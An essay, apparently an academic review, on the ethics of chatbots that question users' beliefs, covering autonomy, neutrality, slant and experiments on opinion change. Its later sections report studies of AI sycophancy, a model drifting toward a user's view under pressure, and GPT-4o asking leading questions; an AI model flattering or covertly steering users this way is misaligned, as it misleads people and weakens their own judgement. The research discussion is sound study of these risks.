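Stevens and Casey suggest in *Asking before Arguing?* that people might object even to good arguments because they can control their beliefs only indirectly, for instance by choosing what to read and whom to listen to. A patient who doesn't want an operation can run away from the surgeon, but a person who has understood an argument can't decide that it will have no effect on her.

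Stevens and Casey give the example of someone who refuses to hear evidence that their partner has been unfaithful, because their country's laws make it impossible to leave the partner. Stevens and Casey regard this refusal as a way of governing one's own life, even if it protects a false belief. An arguer who presents the evidence before the listener can decide whether to hear it takes this control away. Because beliefs depend on each other, neither the arguer nor the listener can know how far the effects will spread.

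Stevens and Casey show that it would be absurd if people always had to ask before they argued, though this requirement seems to follow. People argue all day about things like whether to wear a coat and who should take the dog out. Asking permission also influences people. Someone who is asked "May I tell you why you shouldn't eat lamb?" learns that there is a case against eating lamb. Stories, opinions and displays of emotion change beliefs too, so they would also require permission, as would the request for permission itself, and everybody would have to stay silent.

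Stevens and Casey ask whether arguing poses a greater risk to autonomy than other kinds of talk, where risk is the severity of an interference multiplied by its likelihood. Someone who argues offers the listener a reason, and so presses her to approve of her new belief as well as adopt it. That makes any interference worse. But interference is also less likely, because she can see that someone is trying to change her mind and that the reason may be a bad one. Stevens and Casey call this warning "due notice", and they think it usually makes permission unnecessary.

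Users seem less likely to realise that someone wants to change their minds when they are asked a question than when they are given an argument. The problem is worse when the question contains presuppositions. Stevens and Casey make a similar complaint about explanations that discuss why something is true as if everyone agreed that it was. The company could tell users its purpose in a sentence, such as "We ask everyone this because we think the ethics of eating meat deserves another look."

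Clear notice isn't always enough. Stevens and Casey discuss several situations in which an arguer should ask permission or at least take extra care, and each has an equivalent for a chatbot that questions its users' beliefs.

| Situation | Why notice may not be enough | What the chatbot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The listener is upset, afraid or distracted | She can't examine the argument properly | Ask about care homes on the day her mother goes into hospital |
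| She already agrees | She looks for support and lowers her guard | Ask a vegetarian why eating meat is wrong |
| The argument appeals to someone she admires | Loyalty weakens her scrutiny | Ask whether she knows what her favourite chef thinks of lamb |
| The topic is central to her life | She may not want to hear even a good reason | Ask a believer troubled by doubts whether God exists |
| The topic is private or painful | Raising it may hurt her, whatever the argument | Ask about a recent death |

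When a chatbot invites the vegetarian to explain her own view, she may come away surer of it without having examined it. This is surprising because the question seems friendly. The risk is greater if the chatbot tends to praise whatever its users say.

Stevens and Casey call arguments about topics central to someone's life "momentous" and the rest "mundane". Arguments about how to achieve a goal the listener already has, such as keeping dry, are usually mundane. But it is often hard to tell in advance which kind an argument will be, and the listener knows better than the arguer what is central to her life and whether she is in a fit state to think about it. Stevens and Casey conclude that an arguer should normally stop if the listener says she doesn't want to hear an argument, even if he didn't need permission to begin. He may also need to ask again when the subject changes. Someone who agreed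 to discuss criminal sentencing hasn't agreed to discuss whether God knows the future, even if one topic leads logically to the other.

### The kind question about the lamb

The mildest version of the lamb example, with a friendly question under the recipe, is therefore fairly easy to judge, at least if everyone who wants a meat recipe gets the same question. What Peter did to Claire was very different, because he disrupted a decision she was already making. The woman who wants the lamb recipe isn't deliberating about anything, so the question can only start her thinking. The company has singled nobody out and shown her little distrust. She also hasn't refused to discuss the matter, so Davis's objection hardly applies.

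Stevens and Casey would have more reservations, because the question is about the user's values and not about how to roast a joint. It might matter a great deal to a sheep farmer. But a question that the user can skip works much like a request for permission, since she decides whether to go further, although it may already be bothering her by the time she has read it. The chatbot has imposed on her slightly, and she could reasonably find that tiresome, but "paternalistic" is too strong a word.

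The charge of paternalism is more plausible when the chatbot repeats its question. Suppose the user replies "just the recipe, please", but the chatbot asks again when she wants a chicken recipe on Tuesday and a mince recipe on Thursday. It is now acting against a wish she has expressed. It also seems to be telling her that her first response wasn't good enough, so she has reason to see distrust in a question that was innocent the first time.

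The company might reply that the sheep have much more at stake than she does. Stevens and Casey allow that other people's welfare can justify arguing without permission, and someone who thinks animals count morally could extend this to sheep. But that would only excuse the imposition, and Marshall thinks that even justified persuasion can leave the persuader owing the other person something, perhaps an apology.

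### A grieving user

A man asks a chatbot to help word his mother's funeral notice, and adds that he should never have put her in a home. The chatbot gently asks what makes him think so.

A friend might ask the same question, and it might relieve him of unfair blame. But he is distraught, and the question is about a recent death and a decision he may regret for the rest of his life. Stevens and Casey would ask permission for any one of these reasons. He might start answering only because the chatbot asked, and end up at midnight listing reasons to blame himself. A friend who had known his mother could notice this and stop, but the chatbot has only what he types to go on.

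But Galley's argument about David and Rebecca suggests that if the chatbot ignores the remark, it may seem to treat the man as too fragile to reason with. Galley objects to silence only when it comes from distrust of someone's ability to reason, though, and a person can hold back out of tact. The chatbot can also let the man choose, since he can judge better than it can whether he is ready. It can ask, "Would you like to talk about that, or shall we finish the notice?"

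### A religious believer

A woman asks for help choosing readings for her daughter's baptism and mentions that she has found it hard to pray lately. The chatbot asks what reasons she has for believing in God.

An agnostic might enjoy that question. Stevens and Casey use almost this example to show that the same argument can be mundane for one person and momentous for another. If this woman lost her faith, she might also lose her friends and her plans for raising her daughter. She may have reasonably decided not to look into her doubts this month. Philosophers call a choice "transformative" if it will change what a person cares about in ways she can't foresee, and leaving a religion is a good example. Akhlaghi has proposed a special right that protects such choices. Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, think this right only obscures the matter.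 But they agree with him that interfering with these choices, even by rational persuasion, is justified much less often than people assume.

Marshall explains why it is hard to challenge such beliefs respectfully. People often keep a belief partly for personal reasons, such as belonging to a community or coping with the fear of death. Ignoring those reasons is insensitive, but mentioning them ("Do you believe this because your family does?") is rude because it suggests that the believer hasn't thought properly. Quietly working around them is manipulative. Marshall is writing mainly about politics, and he doesn't conclude that people should stop trying to persuade each other.

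He also thinks some private religious convictions don't raise the problem, because the believer doesn't regard them as proof of how well she reasons. The chatbot could talk openly about what her faith gives her without insulting her intelligence. It could ask whether she wants to discuss her difficulty with prayer or only needs the readings.

A chatbot can offer religious users and atheists the same choice about whether to have their beliefs questioned. If designers tried to avoid the subject of religion by having the chatbot question atheists but never believers, believers might conclude that the company thought their faith too weak to withstand questioning. An atheist may also have just as much invested in her view as a believer does.

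### A user who asked for it

If the woman with the lamb asked the chatbot that morning to challenge her, she chose to face the question that might have irritated her, and choosing what to expose themselves to is how people govern their beliefs. Jackson similarly argues that an author who changes a reader's mind isn't being paternalistic if the reader took the book off the library shelf. If the question reflects any distrust, it is the woman's own distrust of what she will be like at dinner time.

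Her request doesn't permit everything. Marshall imagines a man who sits in a public booth under a sign inviting people to change his mind about the moon landing, which he believes was a hoax. Passers-by don't wrong him by arguing with him. But a skilled persuader who dismantled his whole worldview, ignoring evidence that this was devastating him, would still be insensitive, because the man couldn't have known how much he stood to lose when he put up the sign. A chatbot that never gets tired and has an answer to everything is more like the skilled persuader than the passers-by. The woman agreed only to questions about meat, so the chatbot should ask her again before questioning how she is raising her son.

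At six o'clock she may say that she just wants the recipe. Davis's principle doesn't settle what the chatbot should do, because what she wants now conflicts with what she wanted in the morning. Stevens and Casey would normally respect the later refusal. The chatbot can take both wishes into account by reminding her of what she asked for and asking its question once. If she still says no, it should give her the recipe.

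The case would be harder if she had added in the morning, "Don't let me talk you out of it." She would then have foreseen her refusal and tried to overrule it. But she may have learned since then that her mother is coming to dinner and expects lamb, and the chatbot can't tell whether her will has failed or she has changed her mind. It could ask her. Jackson notes that consulting someone isn't the same as having her consent, so the question would be of little use if the chatbot would keep challenging her whatever she replied.

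## Can the questioner be neutral about where its questions lead?

A woman who has asked a chatbot to challenge her views on eating meat may want to know which conclusion it will steer her towards. Lara and other defenders of Socratic designs reply that it won't steer her towards any. Because SocrAI's criteria are purely formal, she could finish the conversation as a vegan or a meat eater, provided her reasons are consistent and fit the facts. If they are wrong, a questioning chatbot promotes opinions as other advisers do, and users will find it harder to argue with than most because it never states them.

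### Choosing a film

The newest version of the defence is about recommender systems, the software that suggests what to watch, read or buy. Most recommenders infer what people want from their past clicks. Lara and del Valle (2026), in *Are You Sure This is What You Really Want?*, object that people often choose things they wish they didn't want. Someone who watches a romantic comedy every evening may wish she had a taste for historical films. Philosophers call her desire for the comedy first-order and her wish about her own tastes second-order. Lara and del Valle follow Harry Frankfurt in thinking that autonomy depends largely on second-order desires. A recommender that learns from her clicks will keep offering comedies. Asking her to rate them won't help much, because she can rate only what the recommender shows her.

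Lara and del Valle would add a chatbot that discusses what the user wants to want before it recommends anything. It would look at whether her preferences fit together, whether she knows what they involve, and whether she has considered alternatives. It would never suggest that one preference is better than another.

They illustrate this with a short dialogue in which a user wants a film for tonight. The system lists five preferences that seem to lie behind his earlier choices and invites him to correct it. It suggests that he puts philosophically rich films before "easy entertainment", likes science fiction about people and technology, prefers influential works to trendy ones, accepts moral ambiguity, and enjoys speculation that sheds light on present society. He isn't sure about the science fiction and asks what the system means. It replies that he prefers films about how technology changes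 people to films that concentrate on action or spectacle. He disagrees, saying he also likes good-looking films with plenty of action. The system adds entertainment and visual effects to the list, points out a tension with his preference for philosophical films, and says it will give everything equal weight unless he ranks the items. He puts philosophy first, and the system makes its recommendations.

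The exchange is polite, and the user corrects the system without difficulty. But it is an odd model for a Socratic questioner, because the system makes statements about the user for him to confirm and never asks a question. Mortensen thought such statements could lure people into accepting things they hadn't said. Someone who loves car chases also wouldn't describe them as "easy entertainment". When the user rejects the explanation of the science fiction item, the item stays on the list unchanged.

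The conversation then ends with a ranking, which the system applies. The system does not ask this user why philosophy comes first, or whether it still does at the end of a long week, though Lara criticised Savulescu and Maslen's ethical adviser for the same omission. Lara and del Valle propose to fine-tune a language model on exchanges like this one, so any slant in the example could carry over to other subjects.

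### Rules for reasoning

Lara and del Valle concede that formal criteria are not "normatively inert", since any account of good deliberation includes some values. But they distinguish a design that sets conditions for a preference to count as the user's own from one that prescribes which preferences she should have. Under the first, she must have examined the preference, and it must respond to evidence and survive comparison with alternatives. They think only the second would be paternalistic.

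To make this more precise, Lara and del Valle borrow an analysis of competence from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, which treats the person judging, her situation and the structure of her thinking separately. A Socratic system may improve the woman's situation by showing her alternatives, and the structure of her thinking by pointing out inconsistencies, but she must remain the one who judges. The system also shouldn't try to make her want to reason well. Lara and del Valle assume that she already does, which may well not be true of someone who only wanted a film or a recipe.

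The distinction between setting conditions on reasoning and choosing its conclusions is sound, but the conditions can still favour some conclusions. A court's rule against hearsay, for example, doesn't specify a verdict, but it will decide the case if one side has nothing except hearsay. Similarly, a woman who has cooked lamb every Easter since childhood may never have needed an argument for it, whereas most vegans have had to defend their choice at dinner parties. If both must show that their preference survives comparison with alternatives, the vegan starts with an advantage that has little to do with who is right.

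### Which belief to question

Formal criteria also don't determine which belief a chatbot should examine. In *The Maieutic Machine*, the computer scientist Francesca Rossi (2026) argues for AI that asks people questions, but warns that its questions won't be neutral, because somebody or something has to choose what to ask, which assumption to challenge, which perspective to introduce and when to keep going. Rossi adds that people may find this influence especially hard to recognise, because questions seem less directive than statements.

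The woman with the lamb may believe that families should eat together, that local meat is better than imported meat, or that it is fine to spend £30 on a joint when other people are hungry. A chatbot could question any of these beliefs fairly, but if it always asks about animals, it can weaken only her view of animals.

Suppose a chatbot asks an open question about animals to 10,000 people who want meat recipes, and asks nothing of 10,000 others who want lentil recipes. If 2% of those questioned change their minds, 200 people give up meat and nobody takes it up. The effect on a typical user may well be tiny, as it was when *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested covert arguments. But everyone who changes their diet changes it in the same direction, even though no single question was unfair.

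A neutral rule for choosing what to question is hard to find. The chatbot could pick the user's worst inconsistency, but deciding which is worst requires a view about what matters. Picking at random would be neutral but mostly tedious. Letting the user choose is better, though she will rarely choose something she has never thought about, which is where Socratic questioning is most useful. Rossi recommends that the system offer other ways of framing an issue, admit uncertainty, and leave people free to disagree or stop. She also accepts that people sometimes just need an answer.

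### Questions that carry authority

The same question can also affect users differently depending on how they regard the chatbot. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, give the example of Rahij, who can tell Sonja that it is raining and have her take his word for it, or point at the window and let her see for herself. Similarly, an "authority machine" gives people moral advice to accept, while an "inspiration machine" gives them something to think about so that they can reach their own view. Landes and colleagues prefer inspiration, because a person who merely accepts that stealing from a friend is wrong won't understand why, and so won't know what to do in an unfamiliar case. They think SocrAI is among the most promising designs.

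However, they don't think that questions automatically prompt reflection. Asking "Are you *sure* you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" can tell someone what to do as plainly as an instruction. Lara and del Valle's title has the same form, which is slightly awkward. Statements can also prompt reflection. If a machine said that eating steak was right because it would bring the most pleasure, a diner might wonder whether pleasure was really her reason.

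Landes and colleagues offer "why might you choose the vegan pizza over the steak?" as an example of an open question, but it asks only for reasons to choose the pizza. A more even-handed chatbot would also ask why the user might choose the steak.

They recognise that people must think an inspiration machine is worth listening to. In another of their examples, Sonja laughs when Rahij asks whether she ran the right statistical tests, because he always makes that joke. When Billy, who knows a lot about statistics, asks the same thing, she has good reason to check, but also reason to suspect that he has spotted a mistake. A chatbot faces the same difficulty, because the more its users respect it, the more likely they are to take its questions as hints.

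### Loyalty, faith and the last reason

Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, object to the formal criteria themselves, arguing that consistency isn't always good. They give the examples of killing in self-defence, which breaks the rule against killing, and Rosa Parks, who broke the law when she refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. But someone who condemns killing except in self-defence is consistent, and so was Parks. The examples show only that a questioner should let people explain their exceptions, which Lara's design does.

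Volkman and Gabriels have better support in the work of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. He told people about a brother and sister who had consensual sex once, using contraception. Most people condemned it and then looked for reasons, but the story had already ruled out some of the obvious ones. Many kept to their judgement even after repeatedly failing to justify it. Volkman and Gabriels explain that rich Western societies don't teach people to articulate moral reasons based on sanctity, loyalty or authority. People whose morality rests on these may therefore run out of answers sooner than people who talk about harm, without being any more mistaken.

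The criteria don't strictly require this result. If loyalty to her family is one of the woman's basic values, consistency only requires her to be loyal in other matters too. The problem arises when the chatbot has to decide which reasons need further support. Lara and Deckers's questions for SocrAI, which Landes and colleagues reproduce, include "Is this your last reason?" Everyone has to stop giving reasons at some point, so a chatbot that accepted "because it causes suffering" but asked "why?" after "because my family has always done it" would be taking sides, even if it never found fault with anyone's logic.

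Doubt raises a similar problem. A religious believer may think that faith matters most when the arguments seem to go against it, and a chatbot that treats readiness to revise one's views as a virtue conflicts with her view from the start. Many religions have long traditions of argument, and plenty of believers enjoy it, but Lara and del Valle do more than invite people to argue. They suggest that users have little excuse for avoiding a conflict between their own preferences, and cite a philosopher who calls it a form of cowardice to avoid disagreements in close relationships at the cost of honesty. Other people live happily with mixed feelings about lamb, and it isn't obvious that they reason badly.

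### Many mentors

Volkman and Gabriels think it is a mistake to look for a neutral questioner. Socrates had a point of view, they write, and was no "neutral librarian". They also see a dilemma. A system that only makes people more consistent respects their different values, but it will do little for someone who starts with bad values, and may make him more consistently wrong. A system that steers people towards better values has to assume that its designers know which values are better.

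Volkman and Gabriels propose building several AI mentors, each trained in one tradition and open about it. A virtual Socrates, a virtual Confucius and a virtual Epictetus (a Stoic) would debate with the user and perhaps with each other. They compare the result to a library, where each book is partial but readers can choose among them. The user would edit the conversation and have the last word.

This would help the woman who cooks lamb out of tradition. In the *Analects*, a pupil of Confucius wants to end the sacrifice of a sheep at a monthly ceremony. Confucius answers that the pupil cares about the sheep, but he himself cares about the ceremony. A virtual Confucius could help her explain what the Easter meal means to her, while another mentor asked about the lamb, and she would know each mentor's views.

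Somebody still has to choose the mentors, and if they all run on the same language model, they may share its slant. Several mentors can also put more pressure on a person than one. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), people who discussed social issues with a group of AI agents felt more social pressure, and moved further towards the agents' view, than people who talked to a single agent. Mentors who disagreed with each other might not have this effect, but mentors who agreed probably would. Volkman and Gabriels admit that competing perspectives may make moral improvement harder, and say that making things harder is a philosopher's job. That difficulty is less welcome when the user has to decide soon.

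### Slant in answers and in questions

To measure political slant in language models, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers to questions about 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control. They call an answer neutral if both sides approve of it equally and as much as possible. The table gives average approval, on a scale from 0 to 1, for models current in early 2026.

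| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, instructed to present both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |

By default, four of the five models pleased liberals more than conservatives, but the lean varied by subject. On school vouchers, most of the models pleased conservatives more. Instructing the models to present both sides almost removed the gap, so companies can reduce it.

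A chatbot's slant can be moral as well as political. Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, cites evidence that recent ChatGPT models give rather utilitarian answers, judging actions by their overall consequences. Users and developers may both be unaware of this. A questioner with the same leaning would probably ask the woman about the lamb's suffering before asking about Easter.

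These leanings are difficult to measure. *Large Means Left* (2025) found a stronger left-wing bias in larger models, with average scores rising from 9% for the smallest to 22% for the largest. But *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that tests that force a model to pick an answer can create a lean by ruling out balanced replies. The model it examined gave balanced answers to all 84 prompts when it could write freely, although a measure of its internal activity placed nearly all of them slightly on the Republican side. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), Törnberg and Schimmel gave six models three sets of political questions, changed only what they said about the person asking, and found that the answers partly depended on it. Stray and colleagues avoided forced choices by having participants rate answers written in full.

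All of this research concerns answers. The best evidence about questions comes from *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had people in Britain talk aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for about ten minutes. They told one version of the model to maintain that feminism had gone too far, told a second to maintain that it hadn't gone far enough, and gave a third no position. They then looked for questions that assumed a premise and guided the user to confirm it.

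GPT-4o asked leading questions in more of the conversations where it had to argue that feminism had gone too far than in those where it had to argue the opposite. It also changed the subject in 55% of the "too far" conversations, compared with 21% to 27% of the others. Frantzi and colleagues suspect that the model argued less directly because this position went against its leanings, but they acknowledge that good arguments for the position may be scarcer. Either way, the model seems to have used leading questions more when it had less to say. The experiment covered one topic and one model, since retired, and didn't examine which subjects a model raises when it is free to choose.

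Designers can check the wording of questions fairly easily. *SparkMe* (2026) used a language model to look for leading questions in interviews by two AI systems, and put only two questions from one system and three from the other in the worst category. But this method scores each question separately, so it would not flag a chatbot that asked every meat eater an open question about animals and never questioned a vegan.

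To detect that kind of slant, researchers would have to compare what a chatbot asks people on opposite sides. They could also adapt Stray and colleagues' test and have meat eaters and vegans rate the questions. Approval wouldn't be enough, because people may approve of influence they haven't noticed. Frantzi and colleagues' participants found the versions of GPT-4o about equally persuasive, though some versions changed people's minds more than others.

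### Flattery and silence

Defenders of chatbots that question users can reply that the alternatives steer people too. An ordinary chatbot that calls roast lamb a wonderful choice encourages the woman to cook it, and one that provides the recipe without comment treats her choice as normal.

Flattery is the more serious danger. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied people who consulted an AI about conflicts with others. Compared with people whose AI didn't flatter them, those with a flattering AI rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the AI's responses more highly, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. A company guided only by user satisfaction would therefore build more flattery into its AI. Richter argues that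 critical judgement needs resistance, which good friends and teachers provide by not approving of everything.

Chatbots can also start out balanced and then shift toward the user's view. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) includes an example in which a user supports decriminalising abortion and asks for the model's view. The model first says there are substantial arguments on several sides. By the fourth turn, after the user has pressed the point, it says the evidence favours decriminalisation from a public health perspective. The user can't tell whether her arguments were good or the model was just being agreeable.

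Frantzi and colleagues found flattery in 98% of the conversations in which GPT-4o had no assigned position. The flattery made people feel that the model agreed with them, but had no clear connection with whether their opinions changed. A connection would have been hard to find because so few conversations lacked flattery. The result doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, who measured a different outcome, how sure people were of being right in a quarrel.

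A chatbot can also flatter by asking questions. The question "How did you become so thoughtful about food?" invites the woman to admire herself. Users may prefer such questions to ones that expose a contradiction, and a system that learns from their ratings would then ask more of them.

The defenders are right that every chatbot influences its users. But that doesn't justify any particular influence, just as it didn't justify any particular nudge in Sunstein's defence of nudges. A chatbot's silence about animals also has much less effect on a woman who asked for a recipe than its agreement has on someone who asks whether she was right to stop speaking to her sister. The chatbot has a much stronger case for speaking up when the user has raised the moral issue herself.

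### The off switch

Lara and del Valle would consider toning the questioning down or letting users turn it off. They suggest this mainly to make the system more attractive, since they expect that many people would find the questions tiring and that companies would have little financial reason to offer them.

An off switch lets the user avoid questions she doesn't want, but it doesn't reveal which conclusions the questions steer her toward. Turning the questions off may also leave her with the kind of recommender that Lara and del Valle blame for trapping people in their past choices. The company still has to decide whether questioning is on by default, and many people will keep the default.

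A more useful control would let the woman with the lamb see what the chatbot asks people who disagree with her. She could look up the question that comes with a lentil recipe. If there isn't one, she will learn that the company questions one choice and not the other, which she couldn't have learned from her own question, however fairly it was worded.

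## What happens to people's opinions when a chatbot questions them?

If a chatbot's questions never change anyone's mind, one user needn't care what it asks another. Most of the experiments on whether they do are about politics, because researchers can ask people where they stand on a policy, have a chatbot talk to them for a few minutes, and then ask again.

### Guns, abortion and voter ID

José Ramón Enríquez, a political economist at Stanford University, tested a Socratic chatbot in two experiments with 5,000 participants, reported in *Beyond argumentation* (2025). Both took place on deliberation.io, an open-source website for discussing public policy. The chatbot asked people open questions about their positions and their reasons. It gave no opinions or new information, so anyone who changed their mind had to rely on what they already knew.

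The first experiment was about whether people with mental illnesses should be able to buy guns. The trial's public registration, *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* (Braley et al., 2025), lists five groups. Four are included to separate the effect of the questions from the other effects of using a chatbot.

| Group | What people did | What the comparison allows for |
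|---|---|---|
| Socratic dialogue | Answered a chatbot's open questions about their argument | |
| Reflective writing | Wrote four or five sentences supporting their view, without AI | Thinking about the issue alone |
| Emotional regulation | Talked to a chatbot about their feelings on the issue and how to manage them | Calming down |
| Grammar correction | Had a chatbot tidy up their wording | Using AI and writing more clearly |
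| Waiting | Waited for two minutes | The passing of time |

People with extreme positions became more moderate after the Socratic dialogue than after reflective writing, emotional regulation or grammar correction. People with extreme positions tend to look a little more moderate the second time they are asked, because someone at the end of a scale can only move inwards. But that would happen in every group, so it can't explain why the Socratic group moved further.

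The second experiment compared Socratic dialogue with grammar correction on three issues: abortion, handgun regulation and voter ID requirements. Participants with extreme views again moderated their positions. They also donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. The donations are the most persuasive of these results, since a participant who only wanted to please the researchers could have reported a more moderate opinion without donating.

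Of the three issues, the effect was largest for abortion, on which Democrats and Republicans had agreed most to begin with. Perhaps questions work best when people already hold some moderate opinions that they don't usually mention.

According to the registration, the researchers expected that 1,500 people would give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of between six and ten percentage points in how many people compromised. On the same assumptions, the 4,000 people planned for the second experiment would let them detect a difference of about four points. The experiments would probably have missed much smaller effects.

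A month later, some of the changes had lasted and others hadn't. The dialogue also had very little effect on issues that people hadn't discussed. It seems to have changed what they thought about abortion or guns without making them more open-minded in general. A different kind of conversation might do that. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) argue that a staged conversation with an AI can make people more willing to admit that their beliefs might be wrong, a tendency psychologists have usually regarded as a fixed trait.

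### The plan and the paper

Researchers preregister an experiment by publishing their plan in advance, so that they can't report only the results that came out well. Comparing the plan with the paper shows whether they followed it.

The plan was mainly about the quality of people's arguments. Its first outcome was a score from 0 to 6 for how clear, coherent and deep each person's main comment was. To encourage thoughtful comments, the researchers offered one group a dollar for being in the top quarter and another group the chance to win a ticket in a ten-dollar lottery. The second outcome was movement towards the middle. In the paper, moderation has become the main result, and Enríquez reports that it didn't come from better arguments. The researchers had registered both outcomes, so they didn't invent the moderation measure after the first one failed. But a reader who saw only the paper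 might not realise that the first aim had been to improve people's arguments.

Braley and colleagues registered the trial on 26 February 2025 and listed the intervention as running from 6 to 28 February. If those dates are right, most of the first experiment had already happened when they registered it. This is a reason to be somewhat cautious about the results but not to dismiss them, because the plan may have existed in another form earlier, and the second experiment had its own predictions, based on the first. The public entry also doesn't list people's sense of control as an outcome, though the paper draws an important conclusion from it.

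### Changing a view without arguing better

Enríquez analysed the transcripts and found that people's opinions became more moderate because they considered other perspectives more, not because their arguments improved. Suppose a man believes that nobody with a mental illness should own a gun. The chatbot asks whom he has in mind, and he remembers that his brother, who hunts, takes antidepressants. He may come away less sure of a total ban because he has thought about somebody he had left out, even though he can't defend his new position any better than the old one.

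The finding that a chatbot can make people more moderate without improving their arguments is unexpected for theorists of deliberation, who generally suppose that discussion improves opinions by making people justify them. It is also awkward for Lara, who wanted SocrAI to train people to reason well.

The explanation is less certain than the main finding. Enríquez assigned people to the Socratic dialogue at random, but the people in it chose how much to consider other perspectives. Those who considered them more may already have been more willing to change their minds. If the chatbot asked how an opponent might see the issue, a polite person would have mentioned opponents in the reply even without seriously considering their views.

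Moderation is also a flawed measure of success because extreme positions are sometimes right. Someone who wanted to abolish slavery in 1800 held an extreme position, and a chatbot that talked him into a compromise would not have helped him. Enríquez has good reasons to study moderation, because political hostility makes it hard for a country to govern itself. But a chatbot that is meant only to improve how people reason shouldn't be judged by whether they end up in the middle.

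### Reflection or susceptibility?

The people who moderated their opinions most were those who weren't confident in them at the start, those who had little contact with the other party, and those most open to elite cues, the signals that politicians and other prominent people give about what to think. The experiments therefore had the most effect on people who may be easy to influence in general.

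A defender of the chatbot could say that these are the people with the most thinking left to do. Someone who has argued about abortion for years has already heard most of the questions, while someone who only knows people from his own party has never had to answer them. Low confidence might also be reasonable in someone who hasn't thought much about an issue. On this view, the chatbot gave people an opportunity for reflection that their ordinary lives didn't.

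The finding about elite cues is harder to explain this way. People who adopt opinions from politicians may also take hints from a chatbot, especially one provided by a university. The chatbot offered no opinion for them to copy, but a series of searching questions can easily suggest that an opinion needs changing, as the statistics expert's question does in Landes and colleagues' example. A participant who holds an extreme view and is asked "What makes you so sure?" has little trouble guessing that they are expected to moderate it.

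The two explanations could apply to different people, or both to the same person. An experimenter could start to separate them by giving everyone identical questions and varying who seems to be asking. If people changed their opinions more when they thought the questions came from an eminent professor than when they thought they came from a random list, some of the effect would be deference. Questioning people with moderate views would also help. The chatbot would look more like an aid to reflection if they became more extreme as often as extreme people became more moderate, and more like a nudge if nearly everybody drifted towards the middle.

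This matters for the woman with the lamb because a company can't easily limit its questions to people who will reflect rather than merely give in. If she is unsure of herself, she has the most to gain from a good question, but she is also the easiest user to pressure with one.

### Why people trust their own reasons

People can talk themselves into an opinion. In 1954 Irving Janis and Bert King had students give a short talk in favour of an assigned view while other students listened. On two of the three topics, the speakers changed their opinions more than the listeners did. Two years later King and Janis found that students who improvised such a talk changed their opinions more than those who read out a script.

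This is usually called self-persuasion, and there are several plausible reasons why it works. People choose the arguments they find convincing, which a stranger can only guess at. They don't suspect themselves of ulterior motives. And because they have to think about a reason to produce it, they remember it better and consider it more important. But when people find it hard to come up with arguments, their own arguments persuade them no more than somebody else's do.

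Campaigners have used a similar idea in deep canvassing. A canvasser knocks on a voter's door, asks what they think of, say, a law protecting transgender people and why, and doesn't criticise the answer. The two then exchange stories. The canvasser might describe somebody the law affects and ask whether the voter has ever been treated badly for being different. At the end, the canvasser asks for the voter's opinion again.

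The first famous study of the method, published in 2014, was about same-sex marriage, and *Science* retracted it the following year. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who had helped to expose the irregularities in its data, then tested the method properly. In Miami in 2016, they found that one conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. In 2020 they reported three more experiments, in which 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 voters. In one of these, about unauthorised immigrants, conversations that relied only on arguments had no effect, but those in which canvassers also non-judgmentally exchanged stories with voters had a small effect (0.08 standard deviations) that lasted at least four months.

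Deep canvassing is weaker evidence for self-persuasion than it first appears, though it is often taken as proof that gentle questions work where arguments fail. The voters were hearing about other people's lives as well as answering questions. When Kalla and Broockman later compared the ingredients, they found stronger evidence for hearing another person's story than for thinking of a similar experience of one's own. This fits rather better with Enríquez's finding about other perspectives, although his participants had to supply the perspectives themselves. A chatbot would have trouble copying the method honestly, because it has no friends or childhood to talk about and would have to use someone else's stories.

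Enríquez's results also contradict a prediction of self-persuasion. The students in 1954 talked themselves into a view because they had to argue for it. People on deliberation.io argued for the view they already held, so self-persuasion should have made them more extreme.

### When explaining yourself makes you surer

That happened in another experiment. In *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) asked 2,243 Americans about immigration and tariffs to find out whether AI interviewers could improve opinion polls. Some people chose an answer from a list, then explained it to a chatbot, which asked up to three follow-up questions. The researchers had told the chatbot to ask for specific reasons, to find out whether people were open to counterarguments, and not to put words in anyone's mouth.

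*AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025), from Ohio State University, reports that people interviewed by an AI gave on average 0.75 more reasons on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs, and wrote more than twice as many words. But when the researchers asked for their opinions again, people had moved slightly further from the middle of a seven-point scale, by 0.064 points on immigration and 0.045 on tariffs. The shift on immigration is about the same as if six people in a hundred moved one point outwards and the rest did not move. Few pollsters would notice it in a single interview, but it could add up if millions of people had such conversations every week.

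The chatbot in this experiment followed most of the rules that critics of leading questions would want. It asked one open question at a time and suggested no answers, yet people's views still became firmer. Asking the woman with the lamb "Why do you enjoy cooking lamb?" might do more to strengthen her liking for it than a butcher's advertisement would.

Austin and colleagues and Enríquez could both be right, because they measured different people. Austin and colleagues' interviews affected their sample as a whole, while Enríquez reports moderation among people with extreme positions. The questions probably differed too. An interviewer collects reasons, and questions like "Can you tell me more about that?" let a person build up her case. A Socratic questioner is supposed to examine those reasons, and a question like "Would that apply to your brother?" may lead her to give one up.

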